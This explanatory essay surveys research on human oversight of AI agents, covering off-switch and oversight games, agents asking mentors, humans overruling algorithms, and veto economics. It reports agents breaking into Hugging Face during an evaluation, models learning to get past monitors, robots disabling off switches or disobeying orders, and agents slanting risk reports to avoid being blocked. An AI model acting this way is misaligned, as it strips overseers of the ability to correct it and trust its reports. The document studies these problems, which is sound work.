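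The researchers then trained the model on the resulting records but left out actions they judged unreliable. The trained model scored more than 50% higher on a set of AI research tasks than before training, and 28% higher than a version trained without human interaction. Training did not penalize the excluded actions, so it neither directly rewarded the model for hiding them nor directly taught it to avoid them. The advice also arrived after the agent had acted, so it could not have prevented a first catastrophe.

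In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Agents that use tools in training could do similar damage. Pausing a whole run prevents harm that a reviewer of single actions might miss, but it also stops all useful learning.

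Developers who monitor more widely also have to decide whether to train on the results. OpenAI had already used its long-running model's failures to improve that model. If training penalises only the behaviour that a monitor catches, the model could shift to harmful behaviour that the monitor misses, repeating the Road Runner problem. A developer could test for this with a second monitor whose verdicts never affect the reward. If the first monitor's alarms became rarer while the second's did not, the model would probably have learned to get past the first monitor.

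## When should an agent ask before it acts?

In most of the systems described so far, the harness or the gatekeeper decides which actions need review. An agent can also decide to stop and ask. Before deleting old branches, for example, a coding agent could ask whether the user meant the ones on the server. Asking has the same benefits and drawbacks as any other review, but the agent has to weigh them itself, so it needs a good idea of how likely it is to be wrong.

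### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one choice by a robot and one by a person. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain how much the person would value a particular action. It can act without asking, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

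Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Its options have these average values:

- acting: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a perfect reviewer: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring scores 6 points higher than acting because the reviewer prevents that much harm. If the reviewer never errs and asking has no downside, deferring is never worse than the other two options, however confident the robot is, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

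Now suppose the reviewer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 if e is below 6/13, or about 46%. A robot this unsure should therefore defer even to a poor reviewer, if asking has no drawbacks of its own.

The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the more accurate a reviewer must be for deferring to be worthwhile. A robot that puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 30% should defer only if the reviewer errs less than about 2% of the time. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it should not defer to any reviewer who sometimes errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

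By the same reasoning, an overconfident robot is dangerous. Suppose the true chance of harm is 30%, the robot believes it is 1%, and the reviewer errs 10% of the time. The robot acts without asking, which is worth 1 on average, while deferring would have been worth 5.7. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, because it chose worse among its options, and the loss was larger when it had more possible actions.

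A constant error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, the person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means the person errs more often. If β is 5, the person would wrongly stop the +10 action 12% of the time but allow the −20 action only 2% of the time, so deferring would be worth about 6.1.

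The testers in Anthropic's experiment did not behave like this, since they caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If reviewers caught that share and wrongly blocked 3% of harmless actions, deferring would be worth about 1.6 in the example, only 0.6 more than acting. Even a small downside to asking could cancel that benefit.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. It concludes that developers should not build such systems on models that ignore uncertainty. But uncertainty may not be enough. In the original game, the robot learns what the person wants only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide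 for itself.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends this single decision to a long series of decisions. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action, and a control layer around it chooses whether to act or ask. At the same time, the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
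| **Agent asks** | The proposed action runs | The person can allow it, replace it or shut the agent down |

In the main version, both sides receive the same reward at each step:

reward = −λ · (an unsafe action runs) − c_ask · (the agent asks) − c_over · (the person oversees)

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. In one of the experiments, λ was 50 and the other two penalties were 0.1 each. Asking and overseeing together therefore add a penalty of 0.2, so they are worthwhile if the action they prevent has more than a 0.4% chance of being unsafe and the correction causes no detour.

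In their main theorem, Overman and Bayati prove that if an agent benefits from switching from asking to acting at some step, the switch cannot leave the person worse off. The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the interaction is a "potential game", which means that when either side alone changes its behaviour, its own payoff changes by the same amount as a single measure shared by both sides. The second is that being asked more often does not in itself benefit the person, so a question is at best neutral for them apart from its effect on the shared measure.

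Both assumptions hold when the two sides have the same reward, but the theorem is then almost obvious. The guarantee weakens quickly when their interests differ. If each side's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, the person may lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With γ at 0.99, that is 400κ.

The theorem also treats the person's behaviour as fixed. If the person always trusts the agent, asking changes nothing and incurs a penalty of 0.1, so the agent does better by acting, even when the action is unsafe. If the agent never asks, the person gains nothing by overseeing. A trusting person and an agent that never asks could therefore go on allowing unsafe actions indefinitely, because neither can do better by changing alone. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe arrangement exists, there is one that uses the least oversight,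 and neither side can improve on it while keeping it safe. They do not prove that a person and an agent who learn separately will always find it.

In their first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a small grid, froze its behaviour, and then put lava at three places on its route. A simulated person could recognise danger but did not know the way, so each intervention replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. By the end, the agent was asking and the person was overseeing at about 28% of steps, down from about half, and the agent still reached its goal. However, the control layer learned when to ask from penalties for unsafe moves, so this method can't be used for a harm that must not happen even once.

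The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In some steps, the user's instructions left out something important. For example, "Place my first trade on Binance" does not specify what to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange or how much. Language models with about 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the "human". Overman and Bayati trained them on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Over ten runs, the agent asked at an average of 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw at almost the same rates.

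These results show that two models can learn to coordinate, but they provide little evidence about human reviewers. The scenarios guaranteed a safe outcome whenever the agent asked and the other model oversaw. A human reviewer may carelessly approve an action even when the agent asks at the right moment.

The most important limit, shown in the top row of the table, is that the person cannot stop an agent that chooses to act. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to study what makes an agent defer when forced intervention is impractical or impossible. The person can therefore review and block only the actions the agent submits. An agent that overlooks a risk, or is trying to get a harmful action through, can act without asking. In Claude Code, by contrast, the harness holds some actions for review whether or not the agent is unsure about them.

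### When a question carries information

The Oversight Game assumes that both sides know the same facts. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person if they do not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies what happens to the agent's questions when each side has private information.

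In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors have detected a damaged bracket that the operator cannot see from the floor. The operator, for her part, knows how much she values speed and safety, which the robot does not. To her, the grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsafe, so she expects the grab to be worth:

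0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

If the operator regards the robot's question as routine, she will still expect a gain from the grab and approve it. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot that foresees her approval grabs without asking and will probably bring down the stack. But if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator learns from the question that the shelf is unsafe and stops the robot.

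With that understanding, the robot should ask if there is more than about a 12% chance (100/840) that the operator would want to stop the grab. Her initial estimate of the danger no longer affects the decision. Without that understanding, she would stop the robot only if she already thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%.

Apart from approval fatigue, this is another reason for agents to ask sparingly. Even a fully attentive operator learns nothing from a question the robot would have asked anyway. Tong suggests designing the interface so people can recognise a question as a warning, or keeping questions rare enough to be informative.

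Over repeated rounds, the operator could also learn from accidents that this robot's high-speed grabs are dangerous. It would be less destructive for the robot to ask even though she will approve the first time, so that she takes its next question seriously. Tong shows when this is better than never asking, but does not work out the best combination of the two. The analysis covers two possible shelf conditions and two kinds of operator. The robot always knows the shelf's condition, so the analysis does not cover a robot that is only 60% sure of the hazard. Tong did not test the idea with people.

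### Learning from a mentor

To avoid even a first mistake, an agent can ask a mentor (a person or trusted program) to choose its action. This differs from asking the mentor to approve a plan the agent has already made. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a mentor may not recognise a plan as dangerous, even if the mentor would never have followed it.

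Their agent considers many possible models of the world and gives each a probability, which it updates as it learns. It then selects the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them. Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and the threshold is 95%. The agent considers only the first two, which total 96%. It would choose a plan that scores 0.5 under both over one that scores 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other.

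To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, in proportion to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate the score the mentor would get. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case score by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case score is zero, the agent asks.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will very probably never be the first to cause that event. In the example, the agent would ignore a disaster predicted only by the 4% model unless the designers raised the required share above 96%.

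The agent does not need to know which model is correct, but the correct model must be among those it considers. A set broad enough to make that a safe assumption is too large for any practical computer to work through.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid that calculation by having the agent ask when a situation is unfamiliar. They measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product of the probabilities for each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without catastrophe, so a low average error rate is not enough.

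The paper first shows that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, there are cases in which any agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The agent keeps meeting situations it learned nothing about from its earlier questions, so it has to guess.

The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn, and an action the mentor chose in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. The agent then works as follows:

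1. It gives each candidate rule a weight, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the answers.
2. At other steps, it picks a rule according to the weights and looks at the action that rule recommends.
3. If the situation is not close to any in which the mentor chose that action, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the familiarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Over a long enough run, the share of steps at which the agent asks and the total risk it adds to the mentor's own both approach zero.

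An agent may have to run for a very long time before its questions become rare. The guaranteed maximum number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the maximum for a million steps is about 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. An agent might need far fewer, but describing a real software project takes many more than ten numbers, which raises the maximum further.

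The agent in this scheme needs a reliable measure of how similar two situations are, instead of an estimate of its chance of being wrong. Such a measure can be just as hard to get. An agent that compares only the text of commands could treat a dangerous deletion as familiar because the command resembles a harmless one.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions permanently change its environment. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can do so by again asking a mentor and applying the answers to similar situations. The number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the ideal both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

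### How well do today's agents judge when to ask?

Language-model agents ask questions in ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

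These figures leave out the questions an agent should have asked but didn't. Asking could have prevented some of the overstepping that Qu and colleagues saw when users' requests didn't state the limits. The figures also include questions meant to clarify the task, which may have nothing to do with danger.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that a task requires and tests whether the agent asks for it. Leading models completed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The models could do the work and had a way to ask, so most of the drop came from poor judgment about when to ask.

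The benchmark scores an agent's questions by combining precision (the share of its questions that were necessary) with recall (the share of the necessary questions that it asked). An agent that asks about everything therefore scores low. If it asks 50 questions to cover 5 real gaps, its recall is 100% but its precision is 10%, and the F1 score, the usual way of combining the two, is 18%.

The benchmark measures whether agents notice missing information. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) looks more directly at whether they know how likely they are to be wrong. It tested language models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating content, where a model could carry out its own decision or pass it to a person. If the person is always right, a model should escalate when:

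probability of error × cost of an error > cost of escalating

If an error is 20 times as bad as an escalation, the model should act alone only when it is at least 95% sure. Suppose it reports 97% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. It will act, and on average this will do four times as much harm as asking would have. Overconfident models in the study carried out decisions they should have escalated, while underconfident ones escalated decisions they could have handled. Telling every model to ask more often would therefore help the overconfident ones but add needless escalations from the underconfident ones.

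*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that an agent should update its estimate of success as it works, using signs of uncertainty in its own output, and hand the task to a stronger model when that is likely to be worthwhile. In simulations, how well the method worked depended on the accuracy of those estimates. It is not yet known whether the signals from current language models are accurate enough.

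Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. HiL-Bench rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over to other kinds of work. The models in Overman and Bayati's tool-use scenarios also learned to ask selectively. In both cases, however, the researchers decided in advance where a question was needed, which is much harder to do for risks nobody has foreseen.

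## What happens when the reviewer knows less than the agent?

A reviewer who knows less than the agent can still stop dangerous actions, but usually does harm by overruling its ordinary choices. Managers who often overruled a hiring test hired people who left sooner, and most judges who overruled a bail algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have alone. Child-welfare workers did better when a software fault produced wrong risk scores, because they could still see the facts the scores had missed.

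### Recognising danger and choosing the best action

A passenger can tell that a car is going too fast on a snowy road without knowing how to drive or which route is quickest. Similarly, a reviewer can recognise that an action is unacceptably dangerous without comparing all the options, which would be necessary to choose the best one.

Some gatekeepers only need to recognise danger. The people who blocked the Atari agents' catastrophes didn't need to be good at the games. In Overman and Bayati's grid experiment, the agent knew the way to its goal, and the simulated person only had to know where the lava was.

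Problems start when someone imposes their own preferences through a veto meant to prevent damage. Suppose an engineer can block a coding agent's changes to protect a live database. If she starts refusing harmless changes because she would have organised the code differently, and the agent keeps proposing alternatives until it reaches the one she would have written, she is using her veto as an override.

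If an engineer is less skilled than the agent, always overruling it when they disagree makes the code worse. Suppose there are two ways to do each task. The agent picks the better one 80% of the time and the engineer 60%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 44% of tasks, and the agent will be right in 73% of those disagreements. If the engineer always gets her way, the share of good choices falls from 80% to 60%. She may still be excellent at protecting the database, because that depends on how well she recognises a destructive command.

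The two kinds of knowledge can't always be separated. Some dangers are visible only to an expert, or only to the agent, like the damaged bracket that the warehouse robot's sensors detected. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a passenger notices a hazard and makes the car stop on a railway crossing. If there is no safe default, the gatekeeper has to know whether blocking the action is any better than allowing it, which is close to knowing the best action. Leaving old branches on a server for another day is a safe default, so a reviewer can block their deletion without knowing how best to tidy the project.

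### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a robot should ever ignore a person who is worse at choosing than it is. The person orders a particular action and the robot decides whether to obey, whereas in the off-switch game she could only allow an action or stop it. Both want what is best for her, but only she knows what she values, so the robot has to infer it from her orders.

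She also makes mistakes, which follow the formula from the off-switch game, extended to any number of options. The parameter β sets how often she errs, and it is 2 in most of the paper's simulations. At that setting, if she has two options whose values differ by 2, she orders the better one only 73% of the time.

A robot that has learned what a person values can recognise some of the mistaken orders that an obedient robot would carry out. If she has taken the cheapest train on twenty trips and then orders a more expensive but otherwise identical one, she probably pressed the wrong button. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it does better unless the person always gives the best order. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also takes longer to learn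 what she wants because her orders are less reliable evidence.

The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything she cares about. Suppose the model includes only preferences for lower prices and shorter journeys. If she orders a slower, more expensive train because it is the only one with wheelchair access, no preference in the model can explain her choice, so the robot will never obey.

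In simulations, robots whose models left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant details obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than an obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot a model that is too complex rather than one that is too simple.

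They also devised a way for a robot to notice that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and looks for the preferences that best explain each one separately. If its model is adequate, those preferences should nearly always lead it to choose the action she ordered. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this check improved the robot's performance when its model was incomplete and made no difference when the model was complete.

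These simulations modeled people as equations with fixed preferences, and no decision affected the next one. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

The argument for obedience is stronger when the order is to stop, because obeying a mistaken order usually wastes some work, while ignoring a correct one can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Milli and colleagues' example of an order an agent should refuse is a child accidentally switching a self-driving car to manual. Unlike an order to stop, that would remove a protection.

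### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In the field studies, an algorithm recommends an option and a person decides, so a person who rejects the recommendation usually has to choose something else. The studies therefore test how well people choose more than how well they recognise danger.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. The firms struggled to keep workers, and half of those who left had stayed 99 days or less. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

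The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made with those applicants, because a manager with few green applicants has little choice. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 workers hired after testing began.

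Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with other managers at the same location. Employment was 6–7% shorter when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average manager and one who made more exceptions than five in six colleagues.

The data did not include job offers, so this could be misleading if green applicants had turned down the job. But the pattern also held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs. The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. The green and yellow ones stayed about 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red ones hired ahead of them. If the managers had known something special about the red applicants, the red ones should have stayed longer.

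Managers might also have chosen people who worked faster but left sooner. The six firms with data on hourly output showed no sign that exceptions improved it. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' judgment may be more useful for complex jobs, or when managers work with the people they hire and can learn from their hiring mistakes.

### Judges who overruled a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges went against its recommendation in 18% of cases, including more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

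Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more of them get into trouble, even if the judge assesses risk well, so comparing outcomes alone would be unfair to lenient judges.

They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use how misconduct changed as judges released more people in a risk group to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone in it.

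On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. This is a reasonable test of their decisions because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, although some may have had other aims.

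The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who were similar on the factors it used. The main difference seems to be how they used other information. The judges received a report that included details the algorithm didn't use, such as a full description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release.

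Having more information than the algorithm was therefore not enough. It helped only the judges who could tell which information mattered.

### Child-welfare workers who resisted wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what people do when an algorithm malfunctions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county introduced software that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the people involved. A fault made the software read some of those records as zero, so the workers sometimes saw the wrong score, though it was usually close to the right one.

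Using data on 11,802 reports, the researchers later calculated the scores that the workers should have seen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If the workers had followed the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been the same. After investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others.

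The workers corrected less consistently for scores that were too high, and did so clearly only among the highest scores. The software flagged some reports for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to refuse. They sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

It helped that the workers knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account, and could look up the county's records, which still had the correct values. A family's long history of neglect would have been visible there even if the software had counted it as zero, so the workers could respond to it without knowing that the software had a fault.

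Hiring managers and judges also had information that the algorithms lacked, but much of what they added was poor evidence about the outcome, and the hiring test and bail algorithm were working as designed. The child-welfare software had some facts wrong and the workers had the correct ones, so their information was directly relevant to its error.

The study compares the workers' responses to correct and incorrect scores, so it does not show that they would have beaten a score that worked properly. The bail study, by contrast, compares judges with the algorithm itself. The workers had also learned the job before the software arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who have always worked with a score would check the records as carefully. They add that showing the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers that they no longer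 needed to look at the original records.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone, and how well they performed together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

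People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

One experiment used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate in these two:

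| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. People judging hotel reviews did only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. People identifying birds, by contrast, could often recognise a wrong answer. The AI's explanations and confidence ratings made no significant difference on average across the experiments.

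In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a follow-up in *AutoAnalysis* that covered only generative AI, which produces text or images. They found a similar pattern in 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second result comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

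People and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This fits a gatekeeper who watches for danger and leaves the other choices to the agent, but it is only a correlation, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the follow-up, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models are probably older than the ones in use now. If newer models are better than people at more tasks, the earlier results suggest that human overrides will do harm more often, unless people get better at choosing when to override.

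Neither analysis directly measures the value of a gatekeeper. Most of the experiments measured average performance, such as accuracy, speed or quality. A gatekeeper who makes an agent slightly worse on average can still be worth having if the few mistakes they stop would have been disastrous.

### When overruling helps

Whether a reviewer should overrule an agent depends more on how often the reviewer is right when the agent is wrong than on the reviewer's overall accuracy. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, for example, did even worse on the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer had missed than on dangerous commands in general.

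A reviewer who is worse than the agent overall can still improve the result. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example overrules the agent only on the 10% of tasks where she has information it lacks, such as a customer's plans for next month. On those tasks she is right 95% of the time and the agent only 50%. The share of good choices rises from 80% to 84.5%, even though she would do worse than the agent if she made every decision.

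Knowing about a particular kind of error can help in the same way. A reviewer who knows that Anthropic's classifier sometimes reads too much into vague requests can check what the user asked for, even if the reviewer is no better than the classifier at judging other commands.

The evidence therefore supports overruling an agent when the reviewer has relevant information that the agent lacks, or can identify a specific error it has made. For example, a reviewer may know that a colleague is still working on a branch the agent wants to delete. Simply preferring to keep the branch is not enough. Weaker evidence is enough when the possible harm is severe. A reviewer who suspects that a colleague still needs the branch should stop the deletion and ask, even if the suspicion is probably wrong.

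## What does a veto do to open discussion?

A reviewer who knows less than the agent can ask it for information, but the answer may depend on how the agent expects the reviewer to use that information. An agent that expects to be blocked may withhold an idea, slant the evidence, or propose only what it thinks the reviewer will approve. The reviewer then loses information needed to make a good decision.

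Suppose an engineer wants to move her company's database to faster software, and thinks there is a 5% chance of an outage. A review board blocks any change it considers more than 2% likely to cause one. If she doesn't propose the move, the board can't suggest a safer way to do it. If she tells the board that the risk is 1%, it approves a risk it would have refused. If she asks to move only one unimportant table, the company gains very little. Whichever she chooses, the board sees only proposals that look safe, and it may conclude that its rule works well.

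An AI agent can learn to describe risks vaguely without intending to deceive anyone. If training rewards finished tasks and frank descriptions of risk lead to blocks, training will favour vaguer ones. Economic models of this problem assume an agent that chooses its words for their effect, so they apply to an AI agent only to the extent that its training or instructions push it to do so.

### Advice from an agent with different aims

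*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed agent who advises an uninformed principal. The principal then makes a decision that affects them both. The advice is "cheap talk", meaning that the principal can't check it and a false statement carries no penalty of its own. In this model, when the two want different things, the agent in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

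In the standard example, the truth is a number x that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It could be the share of a budget that a project needs. The principal wants the decision to equal x, while the agent wants x + b. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the decision and the number they wanted.

Suppose b is 0.1. If the principal believed every number the agent gave her, the agent would add 0.1 to the truth. She would learn to subtract 0.1, and the agent would add more. She therefore can't rely on exact claims, but the agent can still credibly say whether x is above or below 0.3. The principal then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When x is exactly 0.3, the agent wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two decisions. It therefore prefers 0.15 when x is lower and 0.65 when x is higher, so it has no reason to misreport.

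If the principal decides using the agent's advice, her average loss is then (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. If she lets the agent decide, every decision is 0.1 too high and her loss is 0.1², or 0.01, about a third as much.

When b is 0.3, no statement from the agent is credible. The principal does best to choose 0.5 every time, with an average loss of 1/12 (about 0.083). Letting the agent decide would give a loss of 0.09, so she now does slightly better by keeping control. The two arrangements are equally good when b is about 0.29.

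Even a small conflict makes advice much less informative. The agent can credibly distinguish n ranges only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1, so it can distinguish seven when the conflict, b, is 0.01 and two when it is 0.1. At 0.25 or more there is only one range, and the advice conveys nothing. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) uses this model to show that a principal should usually delegate instead of asking for advice, unless the conflict is large compared with her uncertainty.

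### When keeping a veto helps

With a veto, the agent proposes a decision and the principal either accepts it or falls back on a default. Dessein found that this compromise between deciding and delegating typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

The same example, with b at 0.1 and the default at 0.5, shows why. If x is 0.55, the agent wants 0.65, but the principal would veto that honest request because the default is closer to 0.55. If x is 0.65, the agent wants 0.75, and the principal would accept this if she knew x. But she can't trust a request for 0.75, because an agent that knew x was 0.55 would also make it to escape the default.

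The agent can get past the veto only by asking for 0.9. It prefers the default to 0.9 whenever x is below 0.6, so the principal can infer from the request that x is above 0.6. Every x between 0.4 and 0.6 now leads to a decision of 0.5, and every x between 0.6 and 0.8 leads to 0.9. Elsewhere the agent gets what it wants. The veto improves decisions near the default, but it does more harm by making the agent exaggerate, and the average loss rises from 0.010 to about 0.015.

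| Difference in preferences | Agent decides | Principal decides after advice | Principal keeps a veto, default 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

The last column assumes that the agent asks for as much as the principal will accept. At a difference of 0.3, the agent's choices are so far from what the principal wants that limiting them helps more than the distortion hurts. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates Dessein's condition for this kind of example. With a default of d, full delegation is better if the difference is at most (1 − d)/3. Above that, the veto is better as long as the principal isn't too averse to risk. For a default of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.17.

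The default therefore matters as well as the conflict. Mylovanov shows that a principal who can choose the default can do at least as well with a veto as under any other arrangement. When b is 0.1, her best default is 0.9. The agent then gets its preferred decision up to 0.9 and never anything higher, and her average loss falls to about 0.0087, slightly below the figure for full delegation. The agent has no reason to exaggerate below 0.9, because the principal accepts every proposal there. A gatekeeper for an AI agent can seldom choose the default, because usually nothing happens after a block.

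Dessein also identified cases in which the principal should hand the decision to an intermediary. If b is 0.3, she could appoint a deputy whose preferences lie halfway between hers and the agent's. The agent can tell the deputy something credible, because their preferences differ by only 0.15. The principal's average loss is then about 0.066, slightly lower than with the veto.

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes the general preference for delegation. In his model, a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the agent drop low-quality proposals. The value of a veto therefore depends on whether the agent's self-censorship removes good proposals or bad ones.

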